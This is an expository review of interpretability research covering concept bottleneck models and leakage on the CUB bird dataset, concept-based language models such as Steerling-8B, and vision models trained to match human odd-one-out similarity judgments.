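The standard test for bottleneck models is CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Many published models correctly identify the species, out of 200, in more than 70% of the photographs. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this accuracy the concepts can explain.

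They started by comparing Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, with the original annotations, which record what one online worker saw in each photograph. The two sets agree on about 82% of photograph–concept pairs, and on about 84% of those where the worker was certain. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent, as can happen when the sexes differ in plumage. In the rest, the species label marks a concept as present that the worker did not see, often because a leg or tail was hidden.

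The usual models match the species labels about 95% of the time, which is suspiciously high, because a model that reported only what each photograph shows should disagree with those labels fairly often. Some of the mismatch comes from the workers' mistakes, so such a model might do better than 82%. But the easiest way to reach 95% is to recognize the species and then report its typical attributes, whether or not the photograph shows them.

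Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on only the workers' answers for the 112 concepts, without the photographs. The best of three types identified 37.5% of the birds. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the concepts are informative, but the accuracy is still far below 70%.

This figure is a reference point, not a strict ceiling. Only one worker annotated each photograph, so the annotations contain errors, and cleaner ones would presumably support higher accuracy. Yes-or-no labels also discard differences of degree. A model may legitimately use exactly how orange a beak is, while the classifier receives only the label "orange". An accuracy of 70% therefore does not prove that a model ignores its concepts, but it does need an explanation.

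Espinosa Zarlenga describes the same 112 concepts as complete by construction. The apparent contradiction comes from the labels. Each species has its own profile of majority-vote labels, so a full set of those labels identifies the species, and I(Y;X | C) is zero. But the labels were assigned to the whole species rather than read from each photograph. Judged by what workers could see in each picture, the list is far from complete. Rounding the labels to yes or no doesn't solve this problem, because the rounded profile still identifies the species.

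### Past the concepts or through them

Information that the concepts do not capture can reach the answer by bypassing the concept scores or by being encoded in them. The audit tested for both.

Concept embedding models make the first route easy. They represent each concept as a vector of several numbers and show the user a single score, but the label predictor uses the vectors. Saralajew and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the species from the displayed scores alone. With species labels, the model was right on 76.9% of the photographs and the probe on 69.7%. With per-image labels, the model was right on 67.5% and the probe on 52.2%. A probe on the vectors reached 68.6% with per-image labels, so the vectors contain information about the species that the displayed scores lack. For an ordinary jointly trained bottleneck, the gap between the model and the probe on the scores was 3.6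 points with species labels and 1.0 with per-image labels.

The researchers varied how much of the photograph each feature could depend on, to study what the scores contain. A standard image network uses most or all of the picture to score "orange beak", so the score can depend on the wings, the posture or the background. Each feature in a BagNet depends on one small square patch. The researchers trained each version on concepts alone, with species labels, and then measured how well a linear probe could predict the species from the scores.

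| What each feature can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

Limiting the model to 33-pixel patches reduced the recoverable accuracy by 29 points and brought it close to the 37% reference. Much of the information in ordinary concept scores therefore seems to come from parts of the image away from the attribute. But small patches also exclude some legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing or a pattern across several body parts. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, changing the network may alter more than its field of view, so the 29 points are not an exact measure of leakage.

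Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised the species accuracy of its scores from 43% to 55%, but the scores described the bird less accurately, with concept accuracy falling from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Small patches also let the researchers check where a concept score came from, and the results show that restricting a model to local evidence does not ensure that it uses the right evidence. Their localization test finds the patch that produced the highest response and asks whether its center lies near the relevant body part, within about 34 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. For the model trained on species labels, this was true of 80% of head concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model scored many body and tail concepts from the head, which is a reasonable strategy because a bird's head is a good clue to its species, and the species determines every label. Training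 on per-image labels gave 59% for the head, 46% for the body and 8% for the tail.

In the occlusion test, which works on any model, the researchers blurred the part that a concept refers to and measured how much the concept's score dropped. In the 33-pixel model, the average drop was 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than for a random area. In the concept embedding model, the average drop was 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than for a random area. Yet blurring the part changed that model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, and a person watching the concept scores would have seen almost no change.

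The audit covers one dataset and includes no direct test of corrections. The problem is probably not limited to these birds, since Alshami and colleagues also tested bottlenecks on two datasets of labeled object parts and found a consistently weak link between concepts and the right image regions.

### The case for letting information leak

Espinosa Zarlenga also starts from the fact that real concept lists are incomplete, and concludes that designers should try to control how the missing information reaches the label predictor instead of blocking it. Most earlier work on leakage resisted this conclusion. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. If "scales" is missing from a list of animal attributes, a model restricted to that list will struggle to recognize reptiles. Few people will accept a much less accurate model for the sake of its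 explanations, so the missing information has to reach the label predictor somehow.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Both assume that the representation of each concept splits into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. R stands for all the residuals together. The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C).

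The residuals must contain everything the photograph reveals about the answer beyond the listed concepts. The second is localization:

I(Y;C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The part that a person can correct must tell the label predictor as much about the answer, beyond everything else in the representation, as the true concept would add to the other true concepts. If the residual held a second copy of "curved beak", for example, the correctable part would add almost nothing and correcting it would have little effect.

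In the five-species example, a benign model would keep the beak score at 0 or 1 and add an unnamed number that is high only for falcons. Confirming the curved beak doesn't change that number, so the model still classifies the bird as a falcon.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the training loss:

*L_Y* + λ*L_C* + λ_int*L_int*.

*L_int* is the task loss when the label predictor receives the true value of every concept instead of the predicted one. Training on it encourages sufficiency because, with the true concepts in place, the lowest loss the model can reach is its remaining uncertainty about the answer, H(Y | C) − I(Y;R | C). The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower this minimum only by putting more of the information missing from the concepts into the residual. The proof assumes that localization already holds and that the label predictor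 is flexible enough.

The loss does not directly enforce localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it emerges anyway because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where corrections arrive is simpler than storing it twice. One experiment gives this hypothesis some support. An otherwise ordinary network trained with *L_int* but no concept loss learned to represent the concepts in the neurons that the training procedure had been overwriting, with an average AUC of about 81%.

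The main experiment kept 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. The strict model used only the scores for those 22 concepts, and its label predictor was trained independently. The leaky model used the same scores plus 500 unnamed activations, and its training included *L_int*.

| | Strict model | Leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The leaky model also gained more from corrections overall, and it seemed to use the named concepts in much the same way as the strict model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's label predictor. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without *L_int*, the overlap was only 2.0.

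These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. They are weaker evidence about whether the concepts explain the answer, because the five largest weights can all belong to named concepts while 500 smaller ones together decide between similar species. The similarity in concept accuracy is also weak reassurance, because the experiment used CUB's species labels, which a model can predict well by recognizing the bird, as the audit found. This applies to the strict model too.

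### Correcting only some of the concepts

*L_int* prepares a model for a person who corrects every concept, but people usually correct only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and three colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, tested whether benign leakage makes such partial corrections safe.

They first proved that the two conditions are not enough. Even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes, correcting a concept can raise the expected loss by any amount. This happens because the label predictor learns from predicted concepts and residuals together, including their mistakes. Suppose the encoder often misses curved beaks in photographs taken from the front, and the residual encodes that the bird is facing the camera. The label predictor may learn that "no curved beak, facing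 the camera" means hawk. A birdwatcher who corrects the beak then creates a combination that was rare in training, so the predictor could output any label.

Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the concept representations can guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor. The experiments are stronger evidence against the proposed remedy. Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts from CUB's full set of 312, trained models with unnamed activations on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 raised the average loss by 0.0198 without *L_int* and lowered it by 0.0019 with it. But even with *L_int*, 91.2% of the correction sequences passed through a point where the model did worse than with no corrections.

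That percentage counts increases of any size, and the increases were small. The largest increase in a sequence averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that full correction did without *L_int*. Adding a loss that penalizes each harmful step reduced that average to 0.0004 and the share of affected sequences to 51.4%, with species accuracy unchanged at about 78%. Harm was more common with less complete lists. The model therefore became much safer on average for someone making a few corrections, but it was not reliable in every case.

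The researchers acknowledge that making the corrections in random order is a limitation. A birdwatcher would probably correct the most obvious mistakes first, and those corrections might be more or less harmful than random ones.

### If most of the answer travels outside the concepts

Even if corrections worked perfectly, it would be unclear how much the 22 concepts explain when a model needs 500 unnamed activations to raise its accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3%. A person reading the list would see true statements about the bird, some of which influenced the answer, but could not tell why the model chose one species over another with the same attributes.

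Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are useful, and that experts often explain their own decisions only partially. A strict model with the same incomplete list performs worse without explaining any more of the task, so Espinosa Zarlenga sees no argument for it.

There is at least one argument for the strict model. When it confuses a hawk with a falcon, a reader can tell that the listed concepts don't separate the two, because the label predictor had no other information. If the leaky model gets the bird right, the same list looks like a sufficient reason for the answer even though it isn't. This hardly matters in a bird guide, but an applicant contesting a bank's refusal needs to know whether the decision was settled by the listed reasons or by something unlisted. A partial explanation is much more useful with an estimate of how much it leaves out.

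Debot and Marra (2025) offer such an estimate in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. A side channel is any path, such as the 500 activations, that carries information from the input to the label predictor without going through the named concepts. They run the model normally, then again with the side channel fixed at a value that does not depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same. A score of 90% means fixing the side channel changes one answer in ten.

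In one study, models trained only for accuracy scored low even on adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts identified the digits and were therefore sufficient. A network will use a side channel if it has one, even when it doesn't need it. A model that responds well to corrections of its concepts can still rely heavily on the side channel.

Penalizing answers that depend on the side channel produces a measurable trade-off between accuracy and independence, but the loss of accuracy is sometimes small. For photographs of celebrities, the concepts were facial attributes and the tasks included judging whether the person was young. The most accurate model of one simple type scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. In the "young" task, the penalty moved much of the weight from unnamed activations to concepts such as "gray hair". This is an easier case than identifying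 200 bird species, because with only two possible answers, many predictions will stay the same by chance when the side channel is switched off.

On the addition task, the trade-off between accuracy and independence from the side channel depended on the label predictor. Flexible predictors could be accurate without the side channel. Linear predictors were very inaccurate unless they relied on it entirely, because a weighted sum of the concepts cannot represent the rule. A model may therefore rely heavily on a side channel because its label predictor is too simple, even when the list of concepts is complete.

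Language models also seem to perform worse when they are restricted to concepts. Madsen and colleagues build a model's internal state from named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learns, and a remainder that neither accounts for. They kept the remainder, but when they removed it in a test, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing which of four endings continues a short text, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Without the remainder, concepts accounted for all of the internal state, but only because the design left nothing else in it.

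According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the chosen concepts fundamentally limit the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Better concepts would relax that limit, and leakage may help people find them. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that when graded scores predict the answer much better than rounded ones, experts should look for a missing concept or split an existing one into finer ones. But experts cannot count on the unnamed part of a model to represent the missing concept. In Mahinpei and colleagues' three-concept experiment, one model had a spare, unlabeled activation that could have represented the third concept. It did not do so consistently across training runs, and sometimes it carried information about the two named concepts.

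## Language models with named concepts built in

A bird classifier needs named concepts only for birds, but a language model that writes about any topic would need them for most of what people write about. Those concepts would also have to help predict the next word of a recipe, a proof or a joke. Classifying texts is easier, and models that use named concepts do it well.

### Sorting texts

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues turned an existing language model into a concept bottleneck model. They had ChatGPT write the concepts, one category at a time. For negative Yelp reviews, they gave it a few examples, such as "overpriced" and "unappetizing food", and asked for 100 more. This method produced 208 to 476 concepts for each of four datasets.

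They scored how well each concept fit each training text by comparing vectors, much as the label-free models do for images. They then corrected these scores using each text's correct category. If a review was negative, for example, they set its scores to zero for every concept that ChatGPT had written for positive reviews. They trained a new layer, placed after the language model's own layers, to reproduce the corrected scores, and a linear layer with few nonzero weights to predict the category from them.

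| Texts | Bottleneck, uncorrected scores | Bottleneck, corrected scores | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With corrected scores, the bottleneck roughly matches a black-box model built on the same network, RoBERTa. But the correction puts the correct answer into the concept labels, much as majority voting put the species into the bird labels. A negative review that praises the lobster gets a zero for "amazing flavors", so the concept layer learns to recognize negative reviews as well as good food. Some of the accuracy gained from the correction may therefore come from leakage.

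The concepts still largely match their names. When Sun and colleagues deleted "overpriced" from the Yelp model, its classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews did complain about prices. Online workers also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name fit the texts that activated it most. The average was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a bottleneck trained on 1,000 texts per dataset that a language model had labeled. On film reviews, however, both averaged 3.47. One of the texts that most strongly activated "clever and unexpected humor" was a complaint about a film that treats a knee in the crotch as inherently funny.

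### Writing texts

Sun and colleagues used a different design for text generation. They judged that named concepts alone could not capture everything a model needs to choose the next token (a word or a piece of one), so they added a layer without named concepts beside the concept layer in the language model Llama 3 8B. The final layer uses both. They also used far fewer concepts. In the main experiments, the only concepts were the datasets' own categories: two for each kind of review, four for news and fourteen for encyclopedia entries.

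If the unnamed layer also encodes the category, the final layer doesn't need to use the named concepts. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the category from the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions uninformative. They tested the model by setting one concept to a high value and the others to zero, then checking whether it wrote text of the chosen kind.

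| Texts | Steering success | Steering success without the extra training | Perplexity | Perplexity of black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The extra training clearly makes the named concepts more useful for control, but fluency is harder to judge. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here the original Llama 3 8B, predicts a text. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. Sun and colleagues consider the differences too small to matter, since the perplexity of text that is not fluent can reach about 500. However, with two other base models included, perplexity was higher than the black-box model's in ten of twelve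 comparisons, and it nearly doubled on Yelp reviews. That suggests some loss of fluency, although perplexity is an imperfect measure because dull, repetitive text can score low.

The concepts explain much less here than in classification. In the news model, a reader can see that the concept "sports" is active and can turn it up or down. But which team the model writes as the winner depends mostly on the unnamed layer.

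### A list with 33,732 entries

Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, tried to make the list of concepts long enough for open-ended language. Its model Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, with concept labels throughout. The figures that follow come from Guide Labs.

Madsen and colleagues built the list of concepts from the kind of text the model would learn from. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model, Mistral Small, tag each passage with its topics, purpose and tone. This gave about 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm sorted them into 80,000 groups, putting tags like "missing pet" and "missing dog" together. Mistral Small scored the groups for coherence, and the researchers discarded about 17,000. Mistral Small then named the rest, and the researchers repeatedly merged near-duplicates,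 which left about 33,600 concepts. They added three shorter lists of their own, with about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to AI alignment. A smaller model trained on the labeled passages then labeled the whole training corpus.

No one had to think of the 33,600 topics, but choices in the method still affect which ones are listed. A topic gets an entry if Mistral Small tags it often enough and consistently enough to form a group. Science accounts for 38% of the entries because the documents contained a lot of it. The concepts an overseer might care about most, such as signs of deception, may be rare in ordinary documents, so someone is more likely to have to add them by hand.

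Madsen and colleagues also checked whether people recognize the concepts by showing nine annotators the words most characteristic of the passages labeled with each of 100 concepts. The annotators found a recognizable idea in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. In a second test, covering 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fit the words without knowing who had written the names. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. Language models therefore seem able to name such groups of words about as well as people can. The tests cover only the names and the labeled passages, so they do not establish that a concept inside Steerling-8B means the same thing as its name.

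### What passes through the concepts

Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. For each token, its main network produces a list of numbers, *h*, from which an ordinary model would predict the token directly. Steerling-8B first splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*.

Here *k* is a weighted sum of the directions for the named, or "known", concepts. *u* is the same kind of sum for about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model forms during training without labels, and *ε* is the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can contribute to a token. Because the last step is linear, the score for a candidate token with output weights *w* is exactly *k·w* + *u·w* + *ε·w*.

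The sum is exact because the remainder *ε* is defined as *h* − *k* − *u*, so the sum would equal *h* even if the concept directions were random. In the code outline of Steerling-8B in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), one step subtracts the concepts from the network's output and another adds them back. The constraint comes from training, where one loss rewards the model for detecting the labeled concepts and another trains the discovered concepts to account for what the labeled ones leave over. The training procedure also randomly drops the remainder so that the model cannot depend on it too heavily.

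To measure how well this works, Madsen and colleagues calculate the share of each score that comes from concepts:

(|*k·w*| + |*u·w*|) / (|*k·w*| + |*u·w*| + |*ε·w*|).

The average was 87.6% before the model learned to follow instructions and 89.3% afterward. Guide Labs' model announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), cites a figure of over 84% as evidence that the model is not just using the remainder.

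The percentage combines known and discovered concepts, so it does not show how much the known concepts contribute on their own. Contributions of 8 from known concepts, 1 from discovered ones and 1 from the remainder give 90%, but so do contributions of 1, 8 and 1. The measure can also mislead because it uses absolute values. If known concepts add 5 to a token's score, discovered ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the measure is 91%, even though the known and discovered concepts cancel out and the net score comes entirely from the remainder.

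Removing the remainder is a more direct test, and the results depend on when it is removed. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The larger drop on HellaSwag, described earlier, came from a smaller model that Madsen and colleagues trained without a remainder from the start. A network may need the remainder to learn well but rely on it less once the concepts have taken over much of its role. Even so, a model that does well without the remainder may be relying mainly on its discovered concepts.

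### Whether the concepts do what their names suggest

In *Steerling-8B*, a known concept's contribution is part of the token's score. A critic therefore went too far in an online forum post by objecting that training a model to match labeled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The more serious possibility is that a concept has an effect but its name describes it badly. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. They tried to limit such leakage by often giving the model the correct concept labels early in training instead of its own predictions.

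In Madsen and colleagues' language model, giving a concept a named direction was not enough to make that direction a dependable control. They steered the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations, then had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, once for the presence of the concept and once for quality. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of the two ratings, with a combined score of 1.156 against 1.020 for steering. Training the model specifically to respond to steering then raised the steering score to 1.148.

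The separation between known and discovered concepts also weakened during instruction training. A measure of their statistical overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86, so the unnamed part of the model duplicated more of what the named part represented. Madsen and colleagues suggest this may be because concepts appear differently in conversations than in documents. The duplication makes it harder to know what deleting a named concept removes.

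### How well Steerling-8B performs

Across seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6%, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 49.3% for DeepSeek 7B. Four other models of similar size, including Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, average between 60.0% and 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues emphasize that the six other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, and that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of their average.

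Steerling-8B has a higher average than the older Llama 2 and DeepSeek models only because of GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% after additional training that included more mathematics. Without GSM8K, its average is about 53%, compared with 54% for Llama 2 and 55% for DeepSeek. The instruction-trained version averages 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, above Llama 2 but below DeepSeek, and far below three newer models, which average 52% to 55%.

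These comparisons cannot isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module, using amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold. As computation increased, error fell slightly faster in the models with the module. They conclude that the loss in performance from interpretability does not grow with scale. The result is encouraging, but the trend partly reflects a disadvantage for the smallest models, where the concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The researchers expect the true improvement to be less steep than the fitted one.

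### Concepts that nobody put on the list

The discovered concepts are a compromise between the two positions on interpretability, because the model can form whatever concepts it needs and people find out afterward what they mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a simple way to interpret them. Researchers look at which tokens a concept's direction makes more likely, and name the concept if those tokens share a theme. They found concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages, typing errors and broken characters.

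Curators had left these concepts off the list, yet anyone can understand them immediately. They show that a fixed list misses useful concepts, but they are not machine-only concepts. Guide Labs mentions AlphaGo's move 37 as the kind of knowledge it would like to extract, but this method seems poorly suited to finding it, because a concept with no familiar theme would look like a random collection of tokens, as would a meaningless one. Discovered concepts were less coherent than known ones on a measure computed from the model's own representations, typically scoring 0.20 to 0.30 against 0.35 to 0.45. A language model rated both kinds of concept about equally crisp, but it saw the assigned labels along with the tokens, and a fluent label can make loosely related tokens seem coherent.

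### What a list of topics explains

In both designs, the concept layer comes after nearly all of the network's computation. If Steerling-8B writes that a certain gene causes a disease, its explanation might list "genetic alteration methodologies" and an analytical tone, two concepts Guide Labs gives as examples. These help explain why the sentence uses genetics vocabulary, but they don't show why the model named that gene or whether it had good grounds to. Madsen and colleagues note that their concepts mostly describe the content of passages, and they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

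One response is to place named concepts earlier in the computation. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) puts concept bottlenecks at several layers of a text classifier instead of one near the output. That could show how one concept leads to another, at least when the categories are known in advance. A model that writes open-ended text would also need named concepts for the intermediate steps of reasoning, as well as for topics. Tagging documents is unlikely to supply them, because writers leave many of those steps out.

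## Vision models trained to match human similarity judgements

Bottleneck models and Steerling-8B both depend on a list of concepts, and many of their problems come from what the list leaves out. A softer constraint that needs no list is to train a network to place two images close together in its activation space when people consider them similar. The network can use whatever features achieve this.

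The main example is *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the observation that vision models capture similarities between closely related things, such as dog breeds, much better than broader similarities, such as dogs and fish both being animals.

### The odd-one-out task

Psychologists often measure similarity by showing people three pictures and asking which differs most from the other two. Given a lizard, a dog and a fern, most people would presumably pick the fern, because the other two are animals. An ordinary image classifier might pick the dog. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that one such classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with a similar texture, color or background.

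To get a choice from a network, researchers calculate the dot product of the activations for each pair of images. The pair with the highest value counts as the most similar, and the third image is the odd one out. Suppose a network has only two activations, one for leafy texture and one for animals:

| | Lizard | Dog | Fern | Lizard · dog | Lizard · fern | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
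| Original activations | (1.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2.25 | Dog |
| First divided by 3, second doubled | (0.5, 1) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 0.25 | Fern |

The dog and the fern have a dot product of 0 in both rows. Changing the weights of the two features was enough to produce the human answer without anyone having to name either feature.

The dot products also give the probabilities needed for training. In the second row, the probability that the lizard and the dog are the closest pair is e² / (e² + e^0.25 + e⁰), or about 76%.

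### From human choices to ten million labels

The human data came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made among photographs of 1,854 objects. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two models directly on these choices, the models' accuracy at recognizing ImageNet categories from one example almost always fell below that of the original versions. The networks overfitted, learning the particulars of this small set of pictures.

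The researchers therefore used the human choices only to adjust a "teacher", a large model called SigLIP-So400m that had learned from images with captions. They kept its weights fixed and learned a matrix *W* and a vector *b* that turn its activations *x* into *Wx + b*, a more general version of the reweighting in the example. They fitted *W* and *b* to estimates of how people's choices would divide, so the fit took account of how close each choice was. A penalty kept *W* near a matrix that scales every direction equally, which helps preserve the teacher's finer distinctions. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and the practical maximum is about 66.7% because people disagree with one another.

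The researchers then used the adjusted teacher to label ImageNet. They sorted about 1.3 million images into 500 clusters according to the teacher's activations. They drew ten million sets of three images, each with two from one cluster and a third from another, and recorded the probability the teacher assigned to each of the three pairs in a set.

Finally, they trained other vision models, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities. This step changed the students' own weights and penalized large changes from their original values. Some students were ordinary ImageNet classifiers, DINOv1 and DINOv2 had learned from images without labels, and CapPa had learned to write captions.

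### Agreement with people before and after

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The three images in each triplet came from one, two or three categories. The table gives the share of triplets on which each model chose the same image as most people, before and after training.

| Model | Three categories | One category | Two from one, one from another |
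|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| CapPa | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| One person compared with the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The models beat the last row in two columns because they had to match the majority choice, and a majority vote averages out the quirks in an individual's choices.

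The largest gains were on triplets from three categories, and much of the improvement came from the human choices. In a control experiment where students learned from the same teacher without its human adjustment, the ImageNet classifier reached only 56.2% on these triplets, and DINOv2 fell from 57.4% to 49.4%. The aligned models also tended to be less certain on triplets that took people longer. On triplets from three categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

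Greater capability alone doesn't seem to close this gap, although it should if networks converge on human concepts without help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general-purpose model when the researchers tested it, matched people on 61.3% of the triplets from three categories. In a different test, *Aligned Machine* (2026) found that models representing both images and text agreed with people on 59% to 64% of image comparisons.

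A fixed set of distances cannot fully match human similarity judgments, because those judgments depend on context. For example, people may group a lizard with a fern if the question is about camouflage. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses this by adding a context image to the odd-one-out task. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and add that people differ across cultures and make mistakes that a technical system should perhaps not copy.

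### Few examples and shifted data

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested learning from few examples by freezing each model and training a linear classifier on its activations, with one labeled image per category. Alignment improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its original level. With ten images per category, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points for a small ImageNet classifier, 6.3 for a medium one and 8.3 for a large one.

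Students of the unadjusted teacher improved nearly as much in the one-shot tests, so most of the gain did not come from the human choices. It presumably came from learning from a stronger model. The human adjustment added a small but statistically significant benefit, with better results in 80 of 110 combinations. These results are good evidence that matching human judgments need not reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence that it raises accuracy by much.

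The results on shifted data, where test images differ systematically from training images, are somewhat better evidence for the human contribution. In a BREEDS benchmark, for example, a model might learn to recognize dogs from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then be tested on poodles and German shepherds. Alignment improved every model on all four BREEDS datasets. Even the original teacher model improved when the researchers trained it as a student, although it had no stronger model to learn from. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points.

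Other shifts gave mixed results. Muttenthaler and colleagues report average gains of 1.8 points on corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, and 1.4 points on drawings and other renditions. However, the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing or lost accuracy on the shifted versions of ImageNet. The benefit may therefore shrink as the original models improve.

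The researchers also trained a network from scratch on the teacher's similarity labels alone. It came close to the other aligned models on BREEDS, but reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one example per category, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Networks seem to learn broad categories well from similarity judgments but finer distinctions poorly, so the judgments work better as an addition to ordinary training than as a replacement for it.

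### When alignment makes a model worse

An earlier study, *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024), found clearer losses. It used NIGHTS, a dataset of about 20,000 triplets of synthetic images. Each triplet has a reference image and two variations that show roughly the same subject but differ in pose, layout, color or number of objects. People chose the variation more similar to the reference, and the dataset includes only triplets on which everyone agreed. The researchers trained several models to place the chosen variation closer to the reference than the other one, then compared them with the original models.

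| Task | Measurements that improved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 | DINOv2's average error on simple rendered scenes fell from 1.18 objects to 0.84 |
| Finding the same garment in another photograph | 18 of 18 | CLIP's first result was right 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6% |
| Outlining objects and regions | 16 of 20 | DINO improved on all ten measurements, DINOv2 on six of ten |
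| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 | DINO improved on 17 of 18 measurements, DINOv2 on 10 of 18 |
| Classifying natural photographs | Few; accuracy often fell | Accuracy dropped on flowers and pet breeds |

The aligned models were also better at picking examples to show OpenFlamingo, a model that handles images and text, before it classified a new picture. They maintained their performance on most specialized images, including medical ones.

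The two studies got different results on pet breeds. DINOv2 became much better at recognizing breeds from one example in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, whereas models trained on NIGHTS often got worse at it. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on NIGHTS weakens distinctions between categories that look alike. This is plausible, since people comparing its images attend to pose and layout, and two cats of different breeds can share both. In THINGS, each picture shows a different kind of object, so people have more reason to judge by category.

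Sundaram and colleagues also trained models on the same number of triplets from THINGS, and those models got worse overall at counting and garment retrieval. Training directly on THINGS also failed for Muttenthaler and colleagues, but the same human choices helped when a teacher model passed them on to student models. Human judgments can therefore raise or lower performance, depending on what people compared, how the training used their answers, and the task the model does afterward.

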